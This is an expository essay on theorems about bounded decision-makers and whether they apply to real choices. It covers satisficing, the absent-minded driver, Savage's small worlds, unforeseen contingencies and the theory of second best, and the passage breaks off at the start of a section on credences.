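# Do theorems about bounded agents apply to real decisions, and who has to show it?

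## What does a theorem about a limited decision-maker say?

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it has several options and cannot be sure what each will bring. The classical theory assumes an agent that knows all its options, attaches a probability to every consequence, ranks the consequences on a single scale and calculates without effort or delay. A bounded agent has limited memory, time, information, awareness or computing power, as every person, firm and machine does. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proved many theorems about bounded agents, and people cite some of them as reasons for acting one way rather than another, such as assembling a mixed team or ignoring a piece of information. A proof alone cannot justify such choices, and most disputes over these theorems are about what else the people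 citing them need.

Real agents fall far short of the classical one. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to make sure they contain no contradiction. Checking them would involve about 1.4 tredecillion cases (a 43-digit number) and take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

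The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the subject its usual name, bounded rationality, in 1957. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study he did in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. They seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for but continually disagreed over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to the economics Simon had learned, the two managers should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar produced in either use, and one manager pictured a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other pictured children playing with adult help.

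Twenty years later Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, asked what sort of rational behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. His best-known answer is satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough, then looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer that reaches it. The level rises if good offers come easily and falls if none comes, so the seller is likely to find a buyer eventually. She never needs to know anything about the offers she has not yet seen.

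### Three ways of modelling a limit

To prove anything about a limited agent, a theorist has to write the limit into a mathematical model of the agent and its situation. One way is to assume that the agent still maximises, and add the limit as a constraint or a cost. The economist George Stigler did this in 1961 for the buyer of a second-hand car, who keeps searching until the cost of another search equals its expected gain. Simon treated his house seller similarly in an appendix to the 1955 paper. He showed that the best acceptance price for any day equals the expected proceeds of leaving the house unsold that day and setting the best prices afterwards, so one can calculate the prices by working backwards from the last day.

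Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day she takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half of that day's offers are above this, averaging $17,500, and if she gets one of the others she waits for the third day and expects $15,000. Her minimum price on the first day should therefore be the average of the two, $16,250. As Simon pointed out, this calculation requires virtually complete information about the offers on all the later days. The limited agent in such a model therefore has a harder problem to solve than the unlimited agent had. Many economists still model this way, and they can reply that they claim only that people behave as if they had solved the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia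 of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this defence to Milton Friedman.

A theorist can instead write down the steps the agent follows and prove what results. Satisficing is a procedure of this kind. The economic theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls a model "bad" if its agents break a rule of rationality and the modeller specifies no reasoning that leads them to do so. One of his examples, from work with Martin Osborne, is an election with candidates of the Left, Centre and Right. The Left and Right camps are equally large and the Centre's is smaller. Each voter asks two random people how they intend to vote. If they name different candidates, the voter assumes those two are the front-runners and votes for the one she prefers. Otherwise she votes for her favourite. Centrists dislike the other two candidates equally and always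 vote Centre. This procedure has a single stable pattern of voting intentions, in which the Centre candidate wins despite having the smallest camp, provided that camp holds more than a seventh of the electorate.

The remaining approach leaves the agent's reasoning intact but limits the options or memories it can draw on. Simon's 1955 model already allowed for an agent that considers only some of its options. Other work limits memory. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it must act, it can reconstruct what it has previously known and done, and imperfect recall if it cannot. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists present-day uses for such models: teammates who share a goal but cannot talk, and so can be treated as a single forgetful player; medical software that must delete what it learned about unsuitable blood donors; and safety tests of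 AI agents in simulation, which work only if the agent cannot tell the test from the real thing. Theorists often cannot find the best plan for a forgetful agent either. Tewolde and colleagues tried a commercial solver that failed on all but tiny problems, so they settle for plans that the agent could not improve by deviating on a single occasion.

### What the proof leaves open

However the theorist models the limit, the theorem shows that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. The proof does not establish whether they do hold.

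A firm with fluctuating orders can steady its production and workforce by holding stock, at a cost, and needs a rule for how much to make. Computing the best rule is generally too hard. In 1960, Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Simon assumed that all the firm's costs are quadratic, growing with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The best rule is then a simple linear one, and to use it managers need to know only the expected level of future sales, not how widely sales may vary around it. Simon said in his Nobel lecture that this rule is optimal in the simplified world but "at best" satisfactory for the firm's real problem.

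To get from the one to the other the firm needs an application claim, the claim, separate from the proof, that a model fits a particular real decision well enough for its result to hold there. The claim fails if the model has left out a relevant feature, meaning something in the real situation that would change the model's answer if one put it in. Quadratic costs are symmetric about their lowest point, so a hundred units too many cost as much as a hundred too few. Now take a firm whose customers leave for good when they find the shelf empty. Its costs are lopsided, it should hold extra stock against an unexpectedly busy month, and so the scatter of sales matters to it after all. The linear rule would mislead this firm even though the proof contains no mistake. The model also omits the colour of the warehouse, which does no harm. What separates the two omissions is a fact about the firm, and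 no amount of rereading the proof will turn it up. (The statistician L. J. Savage called the simplified problem a "small world", and worried about the same gap.)

### Prediction, advice and clarification

How well a model must fit depends on what it is for. A model used to predict behaviour must produce outcomes that match the observed ones. Friedman argued in 1953 that this is all a theory needs, however unrealistic its assumptions. Simon thought the argument confused. Friedman's own example was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, but that law predicts well only where there is little air resistance, so its assumption is nearly true there. Simon also doubted how much a successful prediction shows. People usually buy less of a good when its price rises, which follows if they maximise their satisfaction. But as Gary Becker had shown in 1962, it also follows from a wide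 range of irrational rules, because a change in prices alters what people can afford. A model can therefore match aggregate behaviour without showing how individuals decide, and a forecaster who wants to know how they would respond to something new has to care about how they decide.

Advice has to meet different requirements. A normative model, one meant to show how an agent ought to think or choose, can be sound even if nobody already follows it. But the option it ranks first must be the best of those really open to the agent, or close to it, and the agent must be able to carry out the advice. Simon had watched management scientists struggle with this second requirement, since their tools had to run on the data a firm had and the computers it could afford. They could look for the optimum in a simplified world or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and he held that neither approach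 is better in general. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, applies the requirement to the theory of rationality itself. Nobody can require you to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and by the same reasoning nobody can require you to carry out an inference that is beyond you. Many philosophers who study ideal reasoners set such limits aside, and Thorstad allows that the two camps may be assessing different things.

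Rubinstein treats a model in economic theory much like a story, and wants neither predictions nor advice from it. The author has a real situation in mind but does not pretend to describe it fully, and readers draw their own conclusions, if any. Such a model can clarify a concept, but only if its premises are consistent and people recognise its notions from their own thinking. It need not fit any case. Sadrieh (1999), in *Ariel Rubinstein*, a review of Rubinstein's book on the subject, contrasts this with Simon's school, which proposes models to be tested by experiment. The book closes with an exchange between Rubinstein and Simon on the point. Both uses of a theorem are reasonable. A problem arises when one person proves a result to clarify a concept and another quotes it as advice, because the second relies on an application claim that the first never made.

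### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised an example in which a single limit changes the answer. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. He should take the second exit, but he knows that he cannot tell the exits apart and that, when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

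If he must plan a definite action he has only two plans, because he cannot arrange to do different things at junctions that look the same to him. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. Now let him toss a coin at each junction. Half the time he exits at once, a quarter of the time he gets home and a quarter of the time he ends up at the motel, for an average of 1.25. More generally, if he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

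4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

An agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising in a one-person decision. Such an agent faces any given choice at most once, so its expected payoff is an average of what the separate actions would bring, weighted by their probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent does at least as well by taking the best action for certain. The driver faces the same choice twice, so his expected payoff includes *p* multiplied by itself. Plotted against *p*, that payoff is a curve, and its highest point can lie between the two definite plans, *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

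Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Isbell (1957), prove that randomising can help only under what they call absentmindedness, where the agent cannot distinguish two points on the same path. A man who has forgotten this morning's news but knows that he is making this evening's decision, and making it only once, has imperfect recall but gains nothing by randomising. (*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) cites Koller and Megiddo, 1992, for the same fact.) Even an absentminded agent may not gain from it. If the value of the motel rises from 1 to 2, the payoff becomes 4*p* − 2*p*², which is highest at *p* = 1, so the driver should always keep going.

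A friend in the bar who knows the theorem about perfect recall might tell the driver that coins never help. The theorem is correct, but the driver's memory does not meet its conditions, so following this advice would lower his expected payoff by a third of a point. The advice to randomise also has conditions. Piccione and Rubinstein state explicitly that the driver has no external aid to memory. If he could move a key from one pocket to the other as he passes the first junction, he would exit at the second and collect the full 4. If he has nothing to randomise with, the best he can do is 1. Each of the figures 1, 4/3 and 4 is the right answer in some formal model, and the driver has to know which model describes his situation.

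Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in a further difficulty. Suppose the driver has no coin and has decided to continue throughout. When he arrives at a junction, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now has an expected payoff of 2 (half of 4), against 1 for continuing. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he knew all along that he would reach a junction. A coin does not remove the conflict. If his plan is to continue with probability 2/3, then at a junction he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first, and if he now chooses afresh for this junction and any later one, he does best to continue with probability 1/3. The only plan he would not want to change at a junction is to exit with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19, less than that of tossing a fair coin.

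Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction controls only what he does there and must take his conduct at the other as given. If he exits now, he gets 4 with probability 0.4, an expected payoff of 1.6. If he continues, and would exit with probability 1/3 at any later junction, his expected payoff is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that one should never write a decision problem with two indistinguishable points on one path, and recast the driver as two agents, each treating the other's behaviour as fixed. One solution is again to exit with probability 1/3. In a second solution, one agent always exits and the other never does, for an average payoff of 2, which no single absent-minded driver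 can achieve.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to these and other critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accepted that adding specific assumptions removes the paradox, and observed that eminent scholars had added different ones. They saw no compelling reason to rule out a driver who can revise his plan for later junctions as well as for the present one. They concluded that decision theory cannot give sharp answers to problems like this and can at most clarify the logic of the different ways of analysing them. Anyone advising an actual forgetful agent, or an organisation that acts through people who cannot confer, therefore has to find out how much of its later conduct the agent controls when it chooses, because the payoffs and the map of the two junctions do not contain that information.

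## When does a model include every relevant feature?

Leonard Savage gave the classical theory of choice its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). He described every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act assigns one consequence to each state.

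His first example is making an omelet. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelet. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
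| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates chooses as if she assigned each state a probability and each consequence a utility (a number for its worth), then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

You can expand the table to include any complication you think of. If you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, you split each state in two, one in which it would and one in which it wouldn't. If you wonder what you would eat if the omelet were ruined, you replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking the egg and having toast if the omelet is ruined, or breaking it and going to a restaurant in that case. But the definition of a state requires that you have already thought of everything relevant, so anyone who draws up such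 a table has made an application claim before calculating anything.

Taken to its limit, the method would have you decide now how to live the rest of your life in every conceivable circumstance. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice they consider only a small world, which ignores most of the distinctions between states of the fully detailed grand world. If you care only about the one brown egg in a dozen, your small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

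### How a small world can get the probabilities wrong

In Savage's main example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats each option as a certain enjoyment. But the convertible is fragile, which is worth accepting only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family brought a financial emergency, and would be glad of either if prices rose steeply. So "convertible", a consequence in the small world, is an act in the grand world, and its worth depends on states that the small world does not distinguish.

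An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to bad advice. Suppose Jones thinks the holiday has a 50% chance of happening, and the convertible is worth 3 units to him if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. A friend offers him one of two tickets. The holiday ticket wins the convertible if the holiday happens, so it is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. The lottery ticket has a 60% chance of winning the convertible in a draw unrelated to the holiday. The convertible's average value is 2, so the lottery ticket is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and Jones should take the holiday ticket. An adviser who gives the convertible a fixed value of 2 would value the holiday ticket at only ½ × 2 = 1 and recommend the lottery ticket.

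Someone who tried to infer Jones's beliefs from his choices would make a different mistake. Jones likes the holiday ticket exactly as much as a lottery ticket with a 75% chance, since 0.75 × 2 is also 1.5. He therefore seems to think the holiday 75% likely, when he really thinks it 50% likely. Savage derived the general formula. If *h* is the better of two prizes and *g* the worse, the small world yields for an event *B* the probability

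*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*),

where *P* is the grand-world probability, E(*h* − *g*) is the average advantage of the better prize, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is its average advantage if *B* occurs. For Jones, with no prize as the alternative, this is ½ × 3/2 = ¾.

Savage's own illustration was more abstract. The grand-world states are the points of a square, all equally likely, and the small world distinguishes points only by their distance from the left edge. If the prize's worth grows in proportion to that distance, the right half of the square has a grand-world probability of ½ and a small-world probability of ¾. The person's choices in this small world satisfy all seven postulates, so checking them for inconsistency would not expose the error. Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and called it a microcosm only if its probabilities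 also agree with those of the grand world.

They agree if the average advantage of one prize over another is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Numbered tickets drawn from a drum normally meet this condition, because a car is worth the same to Jones whichever number comes up. But to confirm that a real decision meets it, Jones would have to examine the grand world, and he adopted the small one to avoid doing that. Savage felt that the danger of being taken in was remote, but he regarded his failure to find a usable test as "ground for caution".

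Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, reports that the statistician Glenn Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and remarked that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it. Shafer also refined the omelet problem. Suppose a guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. "Five-egg omelet" now covers two different results, a fine omelet and an ordinary one. This does no harm if the five eggs are as likely to be fresh when the sixth is rotten as when it is good. But if all six came from one box, a rotten sixth suggests that the others are old too, so "five-egg omelet" is worth less in the column where the sixth egg is rotten. Drechsler adds that a grand world, being a model, must also leave something out, and that any aspect of the real world could matter to some decision.

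Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds that frame them. An expected-utility analysis is then only an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. On this view, defending the application claim means defending the comparison to gambling. The comparison is poor for Jones's holiday ticket, because the value of a gambler's prize does not depend on the event that wins it.

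In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of a book first printed in 1999, the philosopher James Joyce (2009) credits Richard Jeffrey's decision theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". Jeffrey attached values to whole circumstances instead of to prizes. The value of a broad circumstance is the average of the values of the narrower ones it contains, weighted by their probabilities given the broad one. "Jones wins with the holiday ticket" has the value 3, because he wins with it only when the holiday happens, and "Jones wins with the lottery ticket" has the value 2. The holiday ticket scores 1.5 however finely or coarsely Jones divides the possibilities.

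Many philosophers reject Jeffrey's theory because it can favour an act merely for being a sign of good news, while they would count only what the act causes. But the problem of small worlds returns for causal theories. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce argued that David Lewis's causal theory fails to apply to the small-world decisions people really face, and the paper proposes a variant to meet the objection. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) relaxes a related assumption. Savage's proof requires every consequence to have a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. One such act would have to make a good six-egg omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough if the theory has to cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

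These repairs help only if Jones can say what the convertible is worth with the holiday and without it. If he has never thought of the holiday, he doesn't have those two values to average.

### Which omissions change the answer

Most omissions are harmless because they don't change which act ranks higher. Suppose a model gives act A an advantage of *m* over act B, and everything the model leaves out changes that advantage by a net amount *d*. A's real advantage is then *m* + *d*, so the ranking reverses only if *m* + *d* is below zero.

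Suppose A scores 9 and B scores 7, so that *m* = 2. If the model has left out something that would lower A's score by three units more than B's, then *d* = −3 and *m* + *d* = −1, so B is the better act. If the omission would lower A's score by only one unit more than B's, A is still better by 1. If it would lower both scores by five units, they fall to 4 and 2, *d* is zero and A is still better by 2, although this omission is the largest of the three. To show that the model's recommendation of A is wrong, a critic therefore has to show that the omission would lower A's score by over *m* units more than B's, not just that it is large.

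Because *d* is a net figure, one large omission may not reverse the ranking, while several small ones can. If one omission lowers A's value by three units more than B's, and another lowers B's by two units more than A's, *d* is only −1 and A stays ahead. Five omissions that each lower A's value by an extra half unit are too small to matter alone, but together they make *d* = −2.5 and put B ahead. Examining omissions one at a time does not always give the right *d*. If a site has two pumps and needs only one, the failure of either does no harm, but the failure of both floods the site. An omitted risk counts in proportion to its probability, so a one-in-ten chance that A alone will lose 30 units contributes −3 to *d*.

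The condition compares only A with B. If the model leaves out a third act that would score 10, "do A" is bad advice even if A beats B by 2. The absent-minded driver is in this position if he can move a key from one pocket to the other and nobody has thought of it.

How much a model can leave out without making its recommendation wrong depends on *m*, but many theorems prove only that A is best, not by how much. Someone who knows *m* can calculate the *d* that would overturn the ranking, just as statisticians calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a finding.

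### Should Bayesian theory stay in small worlds?

Bayesian decision theory combines Savage's theory with Bayes' rule, which specifies how an agent should revise its probabilities when evidence arrives. The agent's starting probabilities are its prior. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast two manufacturers. One wants to make a 12-ounce soup can from as little tin as possible, a problem that geometry can solve. The other is designing an aircraft's flight-control system for conditions too complex and uncertain for anyone to claim that a design is optimal.

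In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore argues that Bayesian theory should serve as a general standard of rationality only for problems like the soup can. Savage's postulates require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they include no requirement of accuracy. Binmore asks why a decision-maker should care so much about consistency when physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

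Binmore's answer, on Savage's behalf, is that consistency is a means of testing gut feelings. A decision-maker, Alice, imagines every course that events might take and asks herself what she would believe after each one. Her answers will probably clash, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they fit together. Only then does she have a single prior from which Bayes' rule would yield all those later opinions, and the rule merely saves her from having to remember them. (Savage revised his own answers like this in Paris, when someone pointed out that his replies to a puzzle set by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent.)

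Alice can finish this work only if she can examine every possibility in advance. In a large world, something eventually happens that she never considered. She would be foolish not to think again, and her new opinions may not be the ones Bayes' rule would have produced from the old. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians run the procedure backwards. They start from a prior, often one that treats every state as equally likely because Alice is supposed to know nothing yet, and then update it by Bayes' rule. But such a prior depends on the list of states, and it is odd for Alice to be sure that her list is complete while knowing nothing about how likely anything on it is. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler similarly argued, in a 2009 article quoted in *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019), that without information the choice of a prior is arbitrary, and that it is more rational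 to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

A problem can also be too large to work through even when it contains no surprises. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, consider a shopper choosing any combination of ten goods within a budget. The 1,024 combinations form 523,776 pairs, and Savage's first postulate requires a preference in every pair. An American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. Bossaerts and colleagues reject the defence that people need only choose *as if* they had done the calculation, because anyone whose choices always matched the solution of an intractable problem would have solved it.

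Binmore still accepts the theory's use in game theory, where the rules define a small world, and in statistics when a similar prior has worked well on similar problems. He proposes that an agent who has just been surprised use ranges of probability. For example, if an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing white can be anywhere between 0 and 2/3, and the agent should weigh both limits.

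He overstates Savage's support a little. Savage called planning a whole life in detail utterly ridiculous because no human being could do it. But Savage also wrote that, in principle, using the larger of two worlds does no harm. A Bayesian can fairly conclude that the theory is still the right ideal and that people should approach it as closely as they can.

Bayesians can also point out that Alice has to choose something. If she breaks the postulates, an opponent may be able to offer her a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens. Binmore replies that this threat works only on someone who must always accept one side of any bet, and he doubts that any financier has ever felt obliged to do that. A better Bayesian reply is to add a state called "something else" and give it a probability. Alice cannot say how A or B would turn out in that state, but to rank them she needs only the difference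 between them, *d*. If she has no reason to think that surprises would favour B over A, her best estimate of *d* is zero and she should still choose A.

This seems right, but it makes the model's ranking only a sensible best guess, without the theorem's certainty. It also depends on there being no reason to expect *d* to be negative. If B is a familiar practice and A is new, people have probably already found most of B's drawbacks but not most of A's. Some Bayesians have tried to allow for surprises, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) examines models of learning in which the learner's concepts can change.

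### What the agent has never thought of

A bounded agent has a difficulty that more data about the listed states will not cure, because some relevant features are missing from its list altogether. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, asked when such an agent would nevertheless choose as it would if it were aware of everything. They found two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The uncertain events it overlooks must be statistically independent of those it considers. And if *r* is the utility of the part of the outcome it considers and *u* that of the part it overlooks, total utility must have the form

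*U* = *r* + *u* + *kru*,

where *k* is a constant and both 1 + *kr* and 1 + *ku* are always positive. The overlooked part can then shift or stretch the scores of all the plans together, but cannot change their order. If *k* is zero, the two parts simply add up, and the condition on beliefs is unnecessary.

One of Grant and Quiggin's examples is whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston. Suppose the owner gives each outcome a badness score. She wants a low score, and each loss multiplies it. (Scores work this way for someone whose attitude to gambles over money does not change with her wealth, and they show that such a person meets the condition on utility.) With no loss the score is 1. A flood has a 10% chance and would multiply the score by 4, while the insurance premium multiplies it by 1.4. Her average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 without insurance and 1.4 with it, so she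 does not insure.

She has never considered that she might lose her job, which would multiply the score by 3. If the chance of that is also 10% and is independent of the flood, it multiplies both averages by 1.2, giving 1.56 without insurance and 1.68 with it, so she was right not to insure. But if she would lose her job only in a flood, and always in a flood, because it would put her employer out of business, her average without insurance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1. With insurance it is still 1.68, so she should have bought it.

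Losing her job costs her the same amount of money whether or not she is insured, but it still reverses the ranking because it is worse for her if she has also had an uninsured flood. Equal effects on both acts make a feature safe to leave out only if they are equal in the units used for the ranking, which here are units of badness, not money.

If the two conditions hold, the owner never has reason to change her earlier plans as she discovers more, and an adviser who lists further possibilities only adds to her work. Grant and Quiggin concede that the conditions are "quite stringent". The owner also cannot check them, because both compare what she has considered with what she has not.

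An earlier proof by Grant and Quiggin shows that she also cannot know for certain that she is overlooking anything. In their model, a person knows something if it is true in every state she thinks possible, and those states do not include the things she has left off her list. She can still learn from experience that her lists have usually been incomplete. This gives her a reason to doubt that *d* is zero, but no reason to favor a positive or a negative value. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she might then use rules of thumb that have served people well in such conditions, like the precautionary principle.

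A bounded agent can also overlook what follows from things it already knows. The ideal person in Savage's theory has no doubts about the digits of π, or about any other mathematical question that calculation can settle. Real people have to work out the answers, and they have to stop at some point.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

Savage advised looking before leaping only so far as the looking does not take unreasonably long. Conlisk (1996) insisted in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that thinking uses up resources, so it seems that an agent should weigh those resources against the benefits of thinking. Suppose option A scores 9 and option B scores 7. Another day's inquiry would take 0.5 off the score of whichever option the agent chose, and the agent sees a 20% chance that it would reveal B to be ahead by 1. The inquiry is then worth 0.2 on average, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should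 choose A at once. But the 20% and the 1 are themselves guesses about *d*. The agent could spend time improving them, but would first have to decide whether that was worth the time, and could deliberate about that decision too.

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) traces this regress to the attempt to build cognitive limits into models of rational choice. People do stop after a few steps. According to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), the difficulty is explaining what would make it rational to stop.

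Economic theorists meet the same regress when they build their models. If an agent cannot find the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that it can find the best procedure for choosing one, or the best procedure for choosing procedures. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continued the regress beyond every finite level and showed that, properly interpreted, it generates a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so a theorist can treat a limited agent as an optimiser without contradiction. But the agent's perceptions may leave out something relevant. If the Houston homeowner sees no prospect of learning anything useful from another day's thought, she perceives stopping as the best option, even if her employer is on the same flood plain.

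## Does a result survive when its assumptions are only roughly true?

A model can include every relevant feature and still describe some of them falsely. An idealisation is an assumption that a modeller knows is false but makes to keep the model simple. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) distinguishes Galilean idealisations, which distort a property (as when a physicist sets friction to zero), from Aristotelian ones, which leave out properties that seem not to matter.

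Roussos also draws on Alan Musgrave's work on why people idealise. An engineer might ignore air resistance for any of three reasons. She may think it makes no noticeable difference to a falling hammer, a claim somebody can check. She may intend her result only for cases where it makes no difference, so anyone who applies it to a feather is misusing it. Or she may plan to add air resistance later, and until she does, nobody should rely on her answer for cases where air resistance matters.

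When the engineer adds a little air resistance, her answer changes a little. Other results depend entirely on an idealisation and disappear when it is removed. Roussos gives an example from voting theory. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In 1983 William Gehrlein reported simulations in which such cycles became more likely as the electorate grew. With three candidates, the chance rises from about 5.6% for three voters to about 8.8% for a very large electorate, and it is higher with more candidates. This raised concern that democracy might be irrational, but real elections turned out to produce few cycles.

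Gehrlein assumed that every ranking is equally likely, which makes each contest between two candidates close to a tie, so chance decides the winner. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, A beats B with a probability of about 98% among 10,001 voters and is practically certain to win among a million. Christian List proved that if the rankings depart from equal likelihood in a suitable systematic way, however slightly, the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. If the slight leanings themselves form a cycle, however, a cycle becomes almost certain. An assumption of equal likelihood that is nearly true can therefore give a badly wrong answer.

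### The theory of the second best

Many theorems list the conditions that an agent or an economy must meet to reach the best outcome. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if it cannot meet them all, meeting as many as possible can make the outcome worse.

Suppose a single factory supplies all of a region's paint, and each tin costs $2 to make and does $4 worth of damage to a river. To sell *Q* thousand tins, the factory must charge 12 − *Q* dollars a tin. The net benefit, which is the paint's value to its buyers minus the production costs and the damage, is 6*Q* − *Q*²/2 thousand dollars. This is greatest at *Q* = 6. The region would produce this amount if two conditions held: paint makers competed, which would drive the price down to their costs, and they paid for the damage they do.

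| Conditions met | Tins sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5,000 | $17,500 |
| Competition only | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment for damage only | 3,000 | $13,500 |
| Both | 6,000 | $18,000 |

Meeting only one of the two conditions, competition or a pollution charge, is worse than meeting neither. The monopolist makes less paint to keep the price up, which happens to protect the river. A reformer who cannot get a pollution charge passed should therefore leave the monopoly alone.

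*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) sets out the general theorem. It concerns a quantity that depends on at least three continuous variables, with a constraint on the values they can take together. At the best point, certain ratios hold between the effects of the variables. If a further constraint makes one of these ratios unattainable, the best available point may violate the others too. In Daoust's example, someone's welfare from *a* apples, *b* bananas and *c* cherries is *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. The ideal is 0.577 apples with 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. Daoust then adds a restriction that rules this point out. Under that restriction, someone who kept bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, could reach a welfare of only about 1.097. The best available welfare is 1.108, with 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries.

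The problem arises when variables interact. Daoust's warning signs are variables that work only in combination (a car and petrol), can replace one another (two cars), or spoil one another (drinking and driving). If each variable contributes separately, meeting the remaining conditions is still the right policy. Ending either the monopoly or the pollution would have helped if they had been in unrelated industries.

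"Approximating an ideal" also has several meanings. Suppose that at an ideal party a hundred guests come and there is cake for a hundred. If nobody comes, it would be silly to copy a feature of the ideal by still baking for a hundred. It would be sensible to preserve a relationship from the ideal, one piece per guest, which now means baking none. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem matters because it shows that even preserving relationships can be a mistake.

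Policy-makers often do not know how the variables interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome can be achieved, meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is the best policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012) disputed this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, repeating that the effect of any one change depends on its context. The paint example favours Lipsey, since a reformer can see without detailed figures that a monopolist who makes less paint also pollutes less.

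Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics of second best from its economic interpretation and extends it to the choice of normative principles. The mathematics is therefore also relevant to theorems about bounded agents. Even if a proof shows that an agent does best by meeting five conditions, an agent that can meet at most four might do better by meeting only three.

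### Should a limited reasoner imitate a perfect one?

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Bayesian theory, an ideal reasoner's credences are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability.

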